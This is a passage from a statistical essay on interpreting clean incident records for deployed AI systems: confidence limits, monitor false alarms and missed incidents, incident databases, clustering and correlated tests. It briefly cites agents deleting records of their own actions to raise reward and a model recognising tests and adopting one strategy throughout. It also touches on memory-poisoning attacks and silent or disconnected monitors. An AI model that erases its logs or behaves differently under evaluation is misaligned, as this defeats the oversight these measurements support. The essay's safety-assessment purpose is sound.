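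Both rates are well below the test's 95% upper limit of 0.57%, so the limit alone doesn't show how weakly the test separates them. Readers could calculate the 0.77 from the limit, but few would think to. A plot would show that the curve is still high at both rates and falls only a little between them. This is probably the best reason to draw the curve after zero incidents, even though readers could draw it themselves.

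The assistant's record is much longer, but it has the same problem at lower rates. The likelihood ratio between a rate λ and half that rate is e^(−λT/2), which gives the following values for 10 million clean sessions.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million | 0.0067 |
| 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.61 |
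| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 200 million | 0.95 |

Kaur also works out how strong the evidence should be. If a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that approving the worse model would be a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying a better one, she should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio for rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 takes 9,204 prompts with no harmful output, about 18 times as many as the test had.

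A single harmful output among the 520 prompts would have been stronger evidence than none, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate. When harm is common, a clean test is the stronger evidence. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, it gives a ratio of 0.07, which strongly favours the lower rate. Even one harmful output then favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would produce about five on average.

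Developers can get better evidence from expert testing as well as from more prompts. Kaur imagines a team of expert testers whose campaign would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, unsafe to acceptable. Matching that would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the rates above. But if a campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would not help tell them apart. These percentages are illustrations, and developers would have to measure the real ones on models they already know to be unsafe or acceptable.

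### Do people read graded displays better?

Fraser and colleagues object to an all-or-nothing reading of results, and psychologists have looked for this kind of reading since the 1960s. The cliff effect is their name for a sharp drop in a reader's confidence in a result as the p-value rises above 0.05, even though the evidence has hardly changed.

Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, tested whether graded displays make the drop smaller. They recruited researchers who use statistics in their work and analysed answers from 113 of them. Each participant saw results from an imaginary trial of a medication and used a slider to rate how confident they were that it increased body weight. The p-values behind the results ranged from 0.001 to 0.8, and each participant saw them in four forms:

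- text with the p-value and the 95% interval
- an ordinary 95% interval drawn as a line with end bars
- a gradient plot, whose colour fades outside the 95% interval
- a violin plot, which also narrows as values become less compatible with the data.

Helske and colleagues measured the cliff as the fall in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a p-value of 0.04 and one of 0.06. The average fall was largest with the ordinary interval, at 0.23, compared with 0.19 with text, 0.13 with the violin plot and 0.10 with the gradient plot. In their statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, the violin and gradient plots roughly halved the cliff, from 0.29 with the ordinary interval to 0.15 with either plot. Participants with expertise in statistics and machine learning had the largest cliffs.

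A second experiment, with only 37 usable participants, was less encouraging. Participants compared a treatment group with a control group. The average fall was 0.07 with ordinary intervals and 0.01 with either the gradient plot or a smooth violin plot. It was 0.06 with a violin plot that had visible steps, although participants were most likely to rank that plot first. In the statistical model, the differences between the displays were small.

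Helske and colleagues suggest that the cliff may be more common when people compare an estimate with a fixed value than when they compare two estimates, though the second sample was too small to be sure. A regulator who checks an incident rate against her threshold is comparing an estimate with a fixed value, so the larger effects may be more relevant to her.

But these experiments are only indirect evidence about clean records. All the tasks used averages with roughly symmetrical intervals, not counts. Correll and Gleicher's earlier study, which had the most similar displays, also used averages, with a general audience. No experiment seems to have tested how people read a curve or a limit after a count of zero. Such a curve starts at its highest point and falls on one side only, so readers might handle it quite differently.

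Helske and colleagues expect the cliff to be larger among researchers in general, because they recruited partly through social media and a discussion group that included critics of all-or-nothing readings. They also explained each display to the participants, because a pilot study had found that people misread the violin plot. An operator's customers would get no such training. Every display marked the 95% level in some way, so they did not test the curve without a threshold that Fraser and colleagues recommend.

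A graded display can cause a different mistake. Helske and colleagues warn that a shape that looks like a probability distribution can lead readers to interpret it as one. For the assistant's curve, that interpretation is correct only with a flat prior.

### Readers who choose their own level

Supporters of a single interval can object that a curve lets everyone pick the confidence level that suits them. The company's marketing department could correctly quote the one-sided 68% limit of 1.14 in 10 million, while a critic could correctly quote the 99.9% limit of 6.9 in 10 million from the same curve.

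The danger is greatest when people choose the confidence level after seeing the count. Suppose companies quote the 68% limit after zero incidents and the 95% limit after any incidents. If the true mean count is 1.2, 30% of companies will have zero incidents, and all of those will quote a limit that is too low. This can mislead readers who assume that every published limit has 95% confidence, unless they notice the label "68%".

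However, publishing one limit doesn't prevent this. Since the limit determines the whole curve, the marketing department can turn a 95% limit into a 68% limit by multiplying it by 0.38. A single limit does provide a default, which journalists and customers will mostly repeat. An operator who publishes only a curve leaves someone else to choose the number that people will quote. If every operator reports a limit using the same method and level, readers can also compare those limits fairly.

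A regulator who reads the curve at her own threshold doesn't have to choose a confidence level, but she still has to decide how low the p-value must be. If she sees 13.5% and then decides that 15% is low enough, she makes the same mistake as the marketing department. She can avoid this by announcing both the threshold and the required p-value before the deployment starts. Kaur's template for reporting red-team results similarly requires developers to specify in advance the smallest difference in harm rates that the test should detect.

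## False alarms, missed incidents and the lower bound of zero

The limits so far depend on the operator counting correctly. A monitoring tool can raise false alarms and miss real incidents, and both change what a count of zero means.

False alarms are like background events in a physics experiment, and subtracting their expected number from an unusually low count of alarms can give a negative estimate. If staff investigate every alarm and count only the real incidents, there is nothing to subtract, so the estimate can't be negative.

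An operator with a confirmed count therefore needs the Feldman–Cousins method only to avoid flip-flopping, not to avoid empty intervals.

But staff can't always investigate every alarm when a tool reads millions of sessions. An operator who publishes the raw number of alarms has the same problem as the physicists.

### When the monitor raises no alarms

If the monitoring tool that raises 3 false alarms on average over 10 million sessions raises no alarms in that many sessions, subtracting the 3 expected false alarms gives an estimate of −3 real incidents. The table compares this tool's 90% upper limits on the mean number of real incidents with those for a tool that never raises false alarms.

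| Method | No false alarms expected | 3 false alarms expected |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 2.30 | empty interval |
| Central | 3.00 | empty interval |
| Feldman–Cousins | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The one-sided and central limits each fall by 3, which puts both below zero, though the central limit only just. The Feldman–Cousins limit falls because zero alarms is now improbable whatever the mean number of real incidents. If that mean is 1, the probability of no alarms is only 1.8%. Counts from 1 to 7 all rank higher than zero and have a total probability of 93%, so the method can reach its required 90% without including zero.

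This ranking alone would give a limit of 0.95. Feldman and Cousins found that their limits sometimes rose slightly as the background increased, which made no sense, so they lengthened some intervals to prevent it. This raises the limit to 1.08.

When there are no alarms, the background does not change the likelihood ratio between any two incident rates. The probability of no alarms is e^(−(μ + 3)), which is e^(−μ) multiplied by a constant, and the constant cancels from every ratio. Seeing no alarms is therefore still 7.4 times as probable at μ = 1 as at μ = 3, and the flat-prior limit stays at 2.30.

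A Bayesian limit does move if the prior depends on the background. Jeffreys' prior for this model is proportional to 1/√(μ + b), and under this prior the 90% limit rises from 1.35 to 2.08.

The p-value has a fixed scale, so the constant factor e^(−b) affects it, where b is the expected number of false alarms. Fraser and colleagues give the range of p-values after a count of zero as 0 to e^(−(b + μ)). If b is 3, the top of that range is about one twentieth of what it would be if b were 0, whatever the value of μ. A reader therefore needs to know b to get from the likelihood to the p-value.

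### Should a lucky silence lower the limit?

The worse monitor gives a lower upper limit, 1.08 instead of 2.44. Feldman and Cousins expected this to bother people. They asked why expected background events that did not occur should lower an experiment's limit, and why a well-designed experiment with no background should report a higher limit than a poor one that happened to see no background events.

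Physicists argued over a result from the KARMEN 2 experiment, which was searching for a neutrino oscillation that an experiment at Los Alamos had reported. By summer 1998, the expected count was about 3 background events plus, if the Los Alamos result was right, at least 1 signal event, but KARMEN 2 had detected none. With 4 events expected, the p-value is e^(−4), or 1.8%, which seems to refute the Los Alamos result.

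Woodroofe and Wang (2000), in *The Problem of Low Counts in a Signal Plus Noise Model*, call this analysis suspect. If no events occurred, then no background events occurred, so only the expected signal matters. An experiment that expects 1 signal event would see none with probability e^(−1), or 37%, so a count of zero does not refute the signal. A year later, KARMEN 2 had seen 8 events against an expected background of 7.8, which suggests that its earlier count of zero was probably luck, but it still could not confirm or rule out a signal.

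When the count is low but not zero, nobody knows how many of the events were background. Woodroofe and Roe had proposed using only the fact that the background cannot exceed the count. They divide the usual p-value by the probability that background alone would give a count at least that low. After no alarms, this gives e^(−(μ + 3)) / e^(−3) = e^(−μ), so the 90% limit is again 2.30.

Woodroofe and Wang treated a p-value as a guess at whether a hypothesis is true (1) or false (0), and measured its expected squared error. They proved that when there is a background, some other rule is never worse than the usual p-value and is sometimes better, but no rule improves on this ratio in that way. However, the ratio is always larger than the usual p-value, so its error is larger when the hypothesis is false.

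Particle physicists call the same ratio CLs. Cowan and Lista note that for a Poisson count it always gives the flat-prior limit, and that its coverage is always too high. The excess can be large. If the true mean is just above 2.30, a monitor with 3 expected false alarms will raise no alarms only 0.5% of the time, so the "90%" limit has 99.5% coverage.

Feldman and Cousins reply that the objection comes from reading the limit as a statement about the probability of a rate given the data. A confidence interval only concerns the probability of the data given a rate, and seeing no alarms is less probable when the monitor was expected to raise some.

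They are right about what coverage means, but it has the odd consequence that an operator's limit depends on what it planned to do with alarms, even when there are none. Suppose two operators run the same monitor over the same 10 million sessions and neither gets an alarm. The first had planned to investigate every alarm and count only confirmed incidents, so its count has no background and its limit is 2.44. The second had planned to publish the raw number of alarms, so its limit is 1.08. With no alarms to investigate, both did the same work, yet the operator with the more careful plan has to report the higher limit. A regulator who wants to know about this system, rather than the long-run error rate of a procedure, should treat the two records as equal.

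The dispute is only about unusually low counts. With 3 false alarms expected and 3 alarms observed, the Feldman–Cousins limit is 4.42 and the flat-prior limit is 4.36.

### Publishing the sensitivity as well

Feldman and Cousins suggest publishing a second number, the sensitivity, whenever the count is below the expected background. They define it as the average upper limit that many experiments would give if they had the same expected background and no signal. (In medicine, sensitivity instead means the share of real cases that a test detects.) In their example, with 2 observed events and an expected background of 3.5, the 90% upper limit is 2.7 and the sensitivity is 4.6.

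The table uses their figures to show what happens to a silent monitor as its expected number of false alarms grows.

| Expected false alarms | 90% limit after no alarms | Sensitivity | Chance of no alarms without any real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 3.28 | 37% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 4.42 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 5.18 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 6.76 | 0.005% |

A monitor expected to raise more false alarms gives a smaller upper limit when it records no alarms, but a larger one on average. An operator who reports the limit of 1.08 alongside the sensitivity of 4.42 shows readers that most of the improvement is luck. Cowan and Lista describe the same check, using either the mean or the median limit.

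The second number matters especially when a regulator compares operators. Suppose 200 operators all have flawless systems and monitors that raise 3 false alarms on average. About 10 of the monitors will raise none, and those operators will report an upper limit of 1.08. If the regulator ranks operators by upper limit, they will place ahead of every operator whose monitor never raises a false alarm.

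### Checking a silent monitor

A monitor that averages 3 false alarms rarely raises none, even when there are no real incidents, so an operator who gets no alarms should check whether the monitor was working.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the monitor has failed completely, for example because someone disconnected it from the logs. A failed monitor is always silent, while a working one is silent at most 5% of the time. If the monitor is silent, the probability that it has failed is therefore at least about 17%. The false-alarm rate may also have been lower in deployment than in the tests that measured it, since ordinary users may behave differently from testers.

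Feldman and Cousins italicize a limit as a warning when a count that low would have less than a 1% chance even with no signal. The silent monitor's count of zero has a 5% chance, so its limit would not get this warning, but the limit for a silent monitor with 5 expected false alarms would.

When a monitor that never raises false alarms reports nothing, either there were no incidents or the monitor has failed. The operator can find out which only by testing the monitor.

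### When the monitor misses incidents

Suppose the monitor detects each real incident with probability d, independently of the others. The number of detected incidents then follows a Poisson distribution with mean dλT, and the 95% limit comes from the usual steps:

e^(−dλT) = 0.05

λ ≈ 3.0/(dT)

Particle physicists include the same factor. Cowan and Lista write the expected count as the product of a reaction's rate, the experiment's efficiency at selecting the reaction's events, and the exposure. For 10 million sessions with no detected incidents, the limit depends on d as follows.

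| Share of incidents detected | 95% upper limit on the incident rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million |
| 50% | 6 in 10 million |
| 10% | 3 in 1 million |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 |

The count of zero doesn't show which row applies, because its likelihood, e^(−dλT), depends only on the product of d and λ. An incident rate of 3 in 10 million with a perfect monitor fits the record exactly as well as a rate of 3 in 100,000 with a monitor that detects 1% of incidents. If the monitor detects nothing, every incident rate fits perfectly. More exposure lowers the limit on the product but doesn't separate d from λ.

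False alarms and missed incidents are also linked. An operator who tires of false alarms can raise the monitor's alarm threshold, but this usually lowers d as well. In the extreme case, the monitor never raises an alarm, and the operator records zero incidents no matter how many occur.

### Measuring the share detected

An operator can estimate d by planting known incidents in the sessions and counting how many the monitor catches. This estimate is also uncertain, and one way to allow for that is to split the 5% error probability equally between d and the count. If the monitor catches 20 planted incidents out of 20, the lower limit on d is 0.025^(1/20), or 83%. The matching upper limit on the mean number of detected incidents is 3.69, so the upper limit on the rate is 3.69/0.83, or 4.4 in 10 million. If the monitor catches 100 out of 100, the upper limit on the rate is 3.8 in 10 million.

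This works only if the planted incidents are as easy to detect as real ones. People can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of. If the monitor catches every kind the operator planted but misses another kind that makes up half of all real incidents, then d is 50%, the true limit is twice as high, and the zero count sets no limit on how often the missed kind occurs.

Operators can also compare two independent sources, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents, user complaints reveal 30, and 12 appear in both. The monitor found 12 of the 30 that users complained about, which suggests that it finds 40% of all incidents. If so, there were about 100 in total, and both sources missed about 42 of them.

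With no incidents in either source, this calculation becomes zero divided by zero. To learn how complete its logs are, an operator with no recorded incidents has to apply the calculation to something more common, such as an AI agent's ordinary actions. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions and shutting down the log-forwarding software for 15 to 45 seconds in each run. Two activity logs together missed 17% of the actions. A third record, of the environment's state after the agents finished, recovered about 60% of the missing actions.

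If incidents are missing from the two activity logs as often as other actions are, an operator who searched only those logs would detect at most 83% of incidents, and the upper limit would rise from 3.0 to 3.6 in 10 million. This adjustment accounts only for gaps in the logs, and a monitor can also fail to recognise an incident that was fully recorded.

Theodoro's 95% interval, when computed from all three records, contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Counting another 23 runs with technical faults as failures lowers that rate to 90%. When computed from only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost records in the same outages, so their overlap made them look far more complete than they were.

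The method can also fail without warning. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were 20% more likely to lose the actions that the third record could not show. Coverage fell to 19%, but the intervals barely widened. This is a serious concern because incidents may be the actions most likely to disappear. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted records of their own actions, sometimes unprompted, when this raised their reward.

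### How much do public databases miss?

Someone outside the company may have only public incident databases to rely on, and these record a tiny share of some harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked at conversations in which an American user seeks support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encourages or fails to discourage it. They estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers build mainly from news articles, had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

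These estimates are rough. They start from OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and extend it to all chatbots. They then apply the share of poor responses that OpenAI found in its own tests, which used deliberately challenging conversations and so may overstate the failure rate in ordinary ones. A single database entry can describe many conversations. Counting each conversation separately raises the 2025 total to between 10,000 and 110,000, still less than 3% of the estimate.

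Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the database is almost useless as evidence of a low rate. Twelve entries for 4 million conversations make d about 3 in a million. If a product had 10 million sessions and no entries in the database, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm would be one harmful session in ten.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between an incident and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and its definition of an incident has to cover the case. If 90% of incidents passed each step, 53% would reach the database, compared with fewer than 2% if half passed each step.

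Some incidents are more likely to be missed than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A small company's clean public record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a large one's. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, rules out using any of its counts to estimate failure rates, partly because one research site supplies the largest block of records.

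An operator's own records avoid the later steps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but outsiders cannot check what stays internal. The founders of the AI Incident Database had hoped that companies and governments would share such data. Eight years on, this has not happened as planned, according to a note from the database.

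Compulsory reporting produces much fuller records. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Using estimates of miles driven, they calculate that the rate fell from about 9 to about 5 reports per million miles. A count of zero under such a scheme would be far more informative than a count of zero from a database of news articles.

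Recent zeros need extra caution under any scheme. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that reports can lag days to months behind the events, and corrects for this by estimating the distribution of delays. Suppose an operator counts zero incidents over five months with 2 million sessions in each, and every report takes a month to arrive. Reports from the last month's sessions could not have arrived yet, so the exposure is 8 million sessions rather than 10 million, and the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is 3.7 in 10 million.

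## When incidents are not independent

The limits so far assume that incidents are independent, but incidents in a deployed AI system often share causes. A faulty update can spoil thousands of sessions in an afternoon, and a trick for getting past an assistant's safeguards can spread among users within hours. Statisticians call this clustering. Clustering makes a count of zero weaker evidence of a low incident rate, because a system whose incidents arrive together spends most of its time without any.

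### Incidents in bursts

Suppose each fault in the assistant causes a burst of 10 incidents on average, and the bursts themselves are independent. If the incident rate is λ, the burst rate is λ/10. The record is clean only if there are no bursts, so the chance of a clean record is e^(−λT/10), not e^(−λT). With a mean burst size of m, the 95% limit follows from the usual steps:

e^(−λT/m) = 0.05

λ ≈ 3.0m/T

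For 10 million clean sessions, the upper limit on the burst rate is still 3 in 10 million, but if each burst contains 10 incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate is ten times higher, at 3 in 1 million. An operator could count each burst as one incident and report 3 in 10 million, but readers would then also need the burst size, m, to work out how many users the system might harm. A clean record gives no information about m because it contains no bursts.

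Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model of this kind that Klotz published in 1973, in which r is the chance that another failure immediately follows a failure. The mean burst size is therefore 1/(1 − r). The limit doubles if r is 50%, is ten times as high if r is 90%, and is a hundred times as high if r is 99%.

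### Deployments with different rates

A shared cause can also last for a whole deployment. Suppose many hospitals each run the assistant for 10 million sessions, and the mean incident count differs between hospitals because their staff use it differently. A regulator knows that one hospital reported zero incidents and wants to put an upper bound on the average of these means across all the hospitals.

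Statisticians often describe such variation with a gamma distribution, whose shape k is larger when the hospitals are more alike. The standard deviation of the hospitals' means is their average divided by √k. If μ is now the average mean count, the chance that a randomly chosen hospital has no incidents is

P(0) = (1 + μ/k)^(−k)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for μ gives a 95% limit of k(20^(1/k) − 1).

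| Shape k | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Chance of zero incidents if the average is 3 | 90% limit on the average | 95% limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0% | 5.0% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 32% | 7.3% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 71% | 16% | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 9.0 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 141% | 38% | 50 | 200 |

With k = 10 the correction is small. With k = 0.5, the limit is 200 incidents in 10 million sessions, or 1 in 50,000, so the regulator can learn very little about the average from one hospital's clean record. Going from 90% to 95% confidence quadruples the limit when k is 0.5, compared with a 30% increase when there is no variation.

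The usual limit of 3.0 still holds for the mean count of the hospital that produced the record, as long as its incidents are independent of one another. The record is therefore good evidence about that hospital, but possibly not about others.

Spreading the same exposure over more hospitals lowers the upper limit. If 20 hospitals with k = 0.5 each contribute half a million sessions with no incidents, and their rates vary independently, their total behaves like a single count with k = 10. The 95% limit is then 3.5 expected incidents, compared with 200 if one such hospital had contributed all the sessions. But spreading the exposure doesn't help with a cause that all the hospitals share, such as a flaw in the model.

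### Why variation always makes zero more likely

Suppose half the hospitals have a mean incident count of 1 and half have a mean of 5. Their chances of zero incidents are 36.8% and 0.7%, which average 18.7%. If every hospital had a mean of 3, the chance would be only 5.0%. The average is higher in the mixed group because lowering a hospital's mean from 3 to 1 adds 32 percentage points to its chance of zero incidents, while raising another's from 3 to 5 subtracts only 4.

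The same happens with any pattern of variation, because e^(−μ) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the inequality to AI systems that make repeated attempts at security checks. If some checks are harder than others, assuming they all have the average difficulty underestimates the chance that every attempt at a check fails, and so overestimates how many checks the system will complete.

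A single count of zero is not enough to estimate k. The probability of a clean record is the same 5% for an average of 3.0 with no variation, 3.5 with k = 10, and 19 with k = 1. Even a hundred clean records would not be enough, because an average of zero fits them all perfectly, whatever k is.

An operator therefore has to estimate k from something more common, such as near misses. Under the gamma model, the variance of the counts is μ + μ²/k. If near misses average 20 per hospital with a variance of 60, then 20²/k is 40 and k is 10. The operator must then assume that incidents vary between hospitals as much as near misses do.

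Publishing the whole p-value function does not correct this error, because a curve computed under the wrong model is wrong at every confidence level. The table compares the Poisson curve with the correct one when k = 1.

| Average mean count | Poisson p-value | Correct p-value if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.091 |

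The Poisson curve is too low at every average above zero, and the error grows as the average rises. Readers who choose a very high confidence level to be safe are therefore misled the most. With zero incidents, the likelihood is the same curve, so it has the same error. A Feldman–Cousins limit also fails, because its coverage guarantee assumes Poisson counts. If k is 1 and the true average is just above 3.09, the method's 95% limit will be too low about 24% of the time.

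### Outputs, prompts or categories?

The independent unit in a test of an AI model is often unclear. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) took 90 prompts from a public safety test, five from each of 18 risk categories, and gave each prompt to each model 100 times. This produced 9,000 outputs per model at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes answers least random.

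Under the broadest definition of failure, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of outputs and Gemma 3N E4B in 19.5%. If another model had no failures on the same test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would depend on what counts as an independent trial.

| Independent unit | Number of units | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 9,000 | 0.033% |
| Prompt | 90 | 3.3% |
| Risk category | 18 | 15% |

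The first row is correct if users will send only these 90 prompts, equally often, and the model's repeated answers to each are independent. Usually, though, the prompts stand for thousands of other harmful requests that nobody tested. The model's hundredth refusal of one prompt is then little evidence that it would refuse a different one, so the second row is closer to the truth. The third row applies if the model handles all prompts in a category alike.

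Broadwater treats outputs as independent but calls this a "modeling abstraction" and warns that the resulting uncertainty estimates may be optimistic. To compare temperatures, Broadwater calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole prompts, which avoids treating the 100 answers to a prompt as separate evidence.

Between these extremes, analysts often use an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

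Here n is the number of outputs, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt. If ρ is 0.1, the 9,000 outputs are equivalent to 826 independent ones, and the limit is about 0.36%. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 178, and the limit is about 1.7%. At that correlation, 20 outputs per prompt would already be equivalent to 171 independent ones, and no number of repetitions could raise the total above 180. This fits Broadwater's finding that estimates changed little after 20 to 50 outputs per prompt. A tester with money left over should therefore spend it on new prompts rather than on more outputs per prompt.

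*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) is about attacks that plant malicious records in an AI agent's memory, and it includes a real zero count with this problem. The event of interest occurred in none of 141 trials, which gives an upper limit of 2.65% if the trials are independent. Earlier drafts of the paper presented that figure as a headline result. But the trials came from only nine test configurations, and the configuration determined the outcome. Allowing for this raises the limit to 8.8% if ρ is 0.1 and to 41.7% if ρ is 1.

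The configurations also contributed very unequal numbers of trials, from 1 to 30. Large groups matter more than small ones, so the correct value of m is 26.3, not the average of 15.7. Using the average would make the limit too low.

These corrected limits are still approximate. The effective sample size comes from a formula for the precision of an average, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that the correlation does not determine the chance of a zero count. The proof compares two groups of tasks, each with an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1. In one group, the success rate varies smoothly from task to task. In the other, 47% of tasks are impossible and the rest have a success rate of 19%. If one task is chosen at random and attempted 100 times, the chance of no successes is 9.7% in the first group and 47% in the second. The effective sample size of 9.2 gives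 38% for both.

The same question arises outside safety tests. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials. Suppose 2,995 error-free readings come from only 100 templates, and the software reads each template either correctly every time or never. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is then 3.0%, rather than the 0.1% obtained by treating all the readings as independent.

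One possible shared cause would affect every prompt in a test. Kaur considers a model that recognises it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole test. Every answer then depends on that one choice, so the total evidence from the answers has a limit that adding more prompts cannot raise.

### Attempts that build on one another

Some harms need several steps, and an AI agent may make many attempts at each. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) find in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that what zero successes in tests imply about a long campaign of attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

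They reanalyse a test published in 2024 by Phuong and colleagues, who split a task called "Implement paper" into four milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared state before each one. Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all 40 runs. Phuong and colleagues reported a Bayesian upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial, and made no claim about repeated attempts.

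Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts an agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%. If its chance of passing each milestone were 8.8%, it would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time, so 8.8% is about the highest chance consistent with 40 failures at that confidence level.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. The chance that four particular consecutive attempts all succeed is 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Such a run could start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one is at most just under 1%. A computer-assisted proof shows that the chance stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts.

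If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in any positions. The chance of getting them is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same 40 failures therefore support a 1% limit for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress, compared with 169 if it does not.

The gap widens in longer campaigns. Limiting the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed test runs if the agent loses its progress and 16 million if it keeps its progress. An agent that saves files and notes between sessions is probably closer to the second case.

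These figures also assume that the chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than it was in the tests, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden common cause breaks this assumption. Their example has two milestones and two attempts, and the agent keeps its progress. In a fraction of campaigns every attempt succeeds, and in the rest every attempt fails.

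Suppose that fraction is 1%, perhaps because the agent occasionally finds a password that opens every system it needs. Tests of each milestone from a fresh start would show a 1% success rate. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply the two rates and get 1 in 10,000, but the true chance of completing the task is 1 in 100.

A common cause like this would also invalidate the result for four milestones. The 40 failures are compatible with a cause present in 8.8% of campaigns, in which case the agent would complete the task in four attempts 8.8% of the time. The record therefore could not support a 1% limit for any campaign long enough to finish the task. More tests of separate milestones would lower the 8.8%, but they could not show whether such a cause exists, because each test starts from scratch.

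Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the tests do not check this assumption. The assumption can also fail if the agent improves with practice or if the prepared states differ from those it reaches by itself. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

### Conservative bounds for an assessor who doubts independence

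An assessor often suspects that failures are correlated but does not know how strongly. Salako and Zhao include this uncertainty in conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

They begin with software that passes every test, and ask how confident an assessor can be that its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. This was the target for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The assessor has a complete prior distribution for the failure probability and is 5% confident that test results are positively correlated, meaning that failures tend to follow failures and successes to follow successes. As tests without failures accumulate, her confidence that the software meets the target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

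In the extreme case of the Klotz model, r is 1 and the software either passes every test or fails every test. Software with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 0.9999 probability of passing every test, however many are run. More tests make every explanation of the clean record less likely except this all-or-nothing case.

In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) no longer require a full prior from the assessor. She supplies the same inputs as for driverless cars, including the engineering goal ε and her confidence θ that the software meets it, plus her confidence φ that the results are positively correlated. She also supplies her confidence that they are negatively correlated, meaning that failures and successes tend to alternate, but this input has hardly any effect after a clean record.

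If φ is no more than 1 − θ, and the goal ε and the limit p are both small, her confidence after n clean tests that the failure probability is at most p is at least about

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−pn) + φ)

Without φ, this is the formula Zhao and colleagues used for driverless cars. The new term in the denominator does not shrink as n grows, so her confidence cannot meaningfully exceed θ/(θ + φ). If she is 90% confident in the goal, she can reach 95% confidence in a small limit only if her doubt φ is below about 4.7%, and 99% only if it is below about 0.9%.

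In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software passes 100,000 tests and the goal is a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the 99% limit on that probability is 4.7 in 100,000. They report that with only 0.35% confidence in positive correlation, the limit is 0.1, or one failure in every ten tests.

This happens abruptly for the assistant with 10 million clean sessions, for example. The table uses the earlier goal of 1 incident in a billion sessions and 90% confidence that the assistant meets it.

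| Confidence in positive correlation (φ) | 95% upper limit on the incident rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.76 in 10 million |
| 1% | 0.89 in 10 million |
| 3% | 1.4 in 10 million |
| 4% | 2.2 in 10 million |
| 4.5% | 3.4 in 10 million |
| 5% | 1 in 16 |

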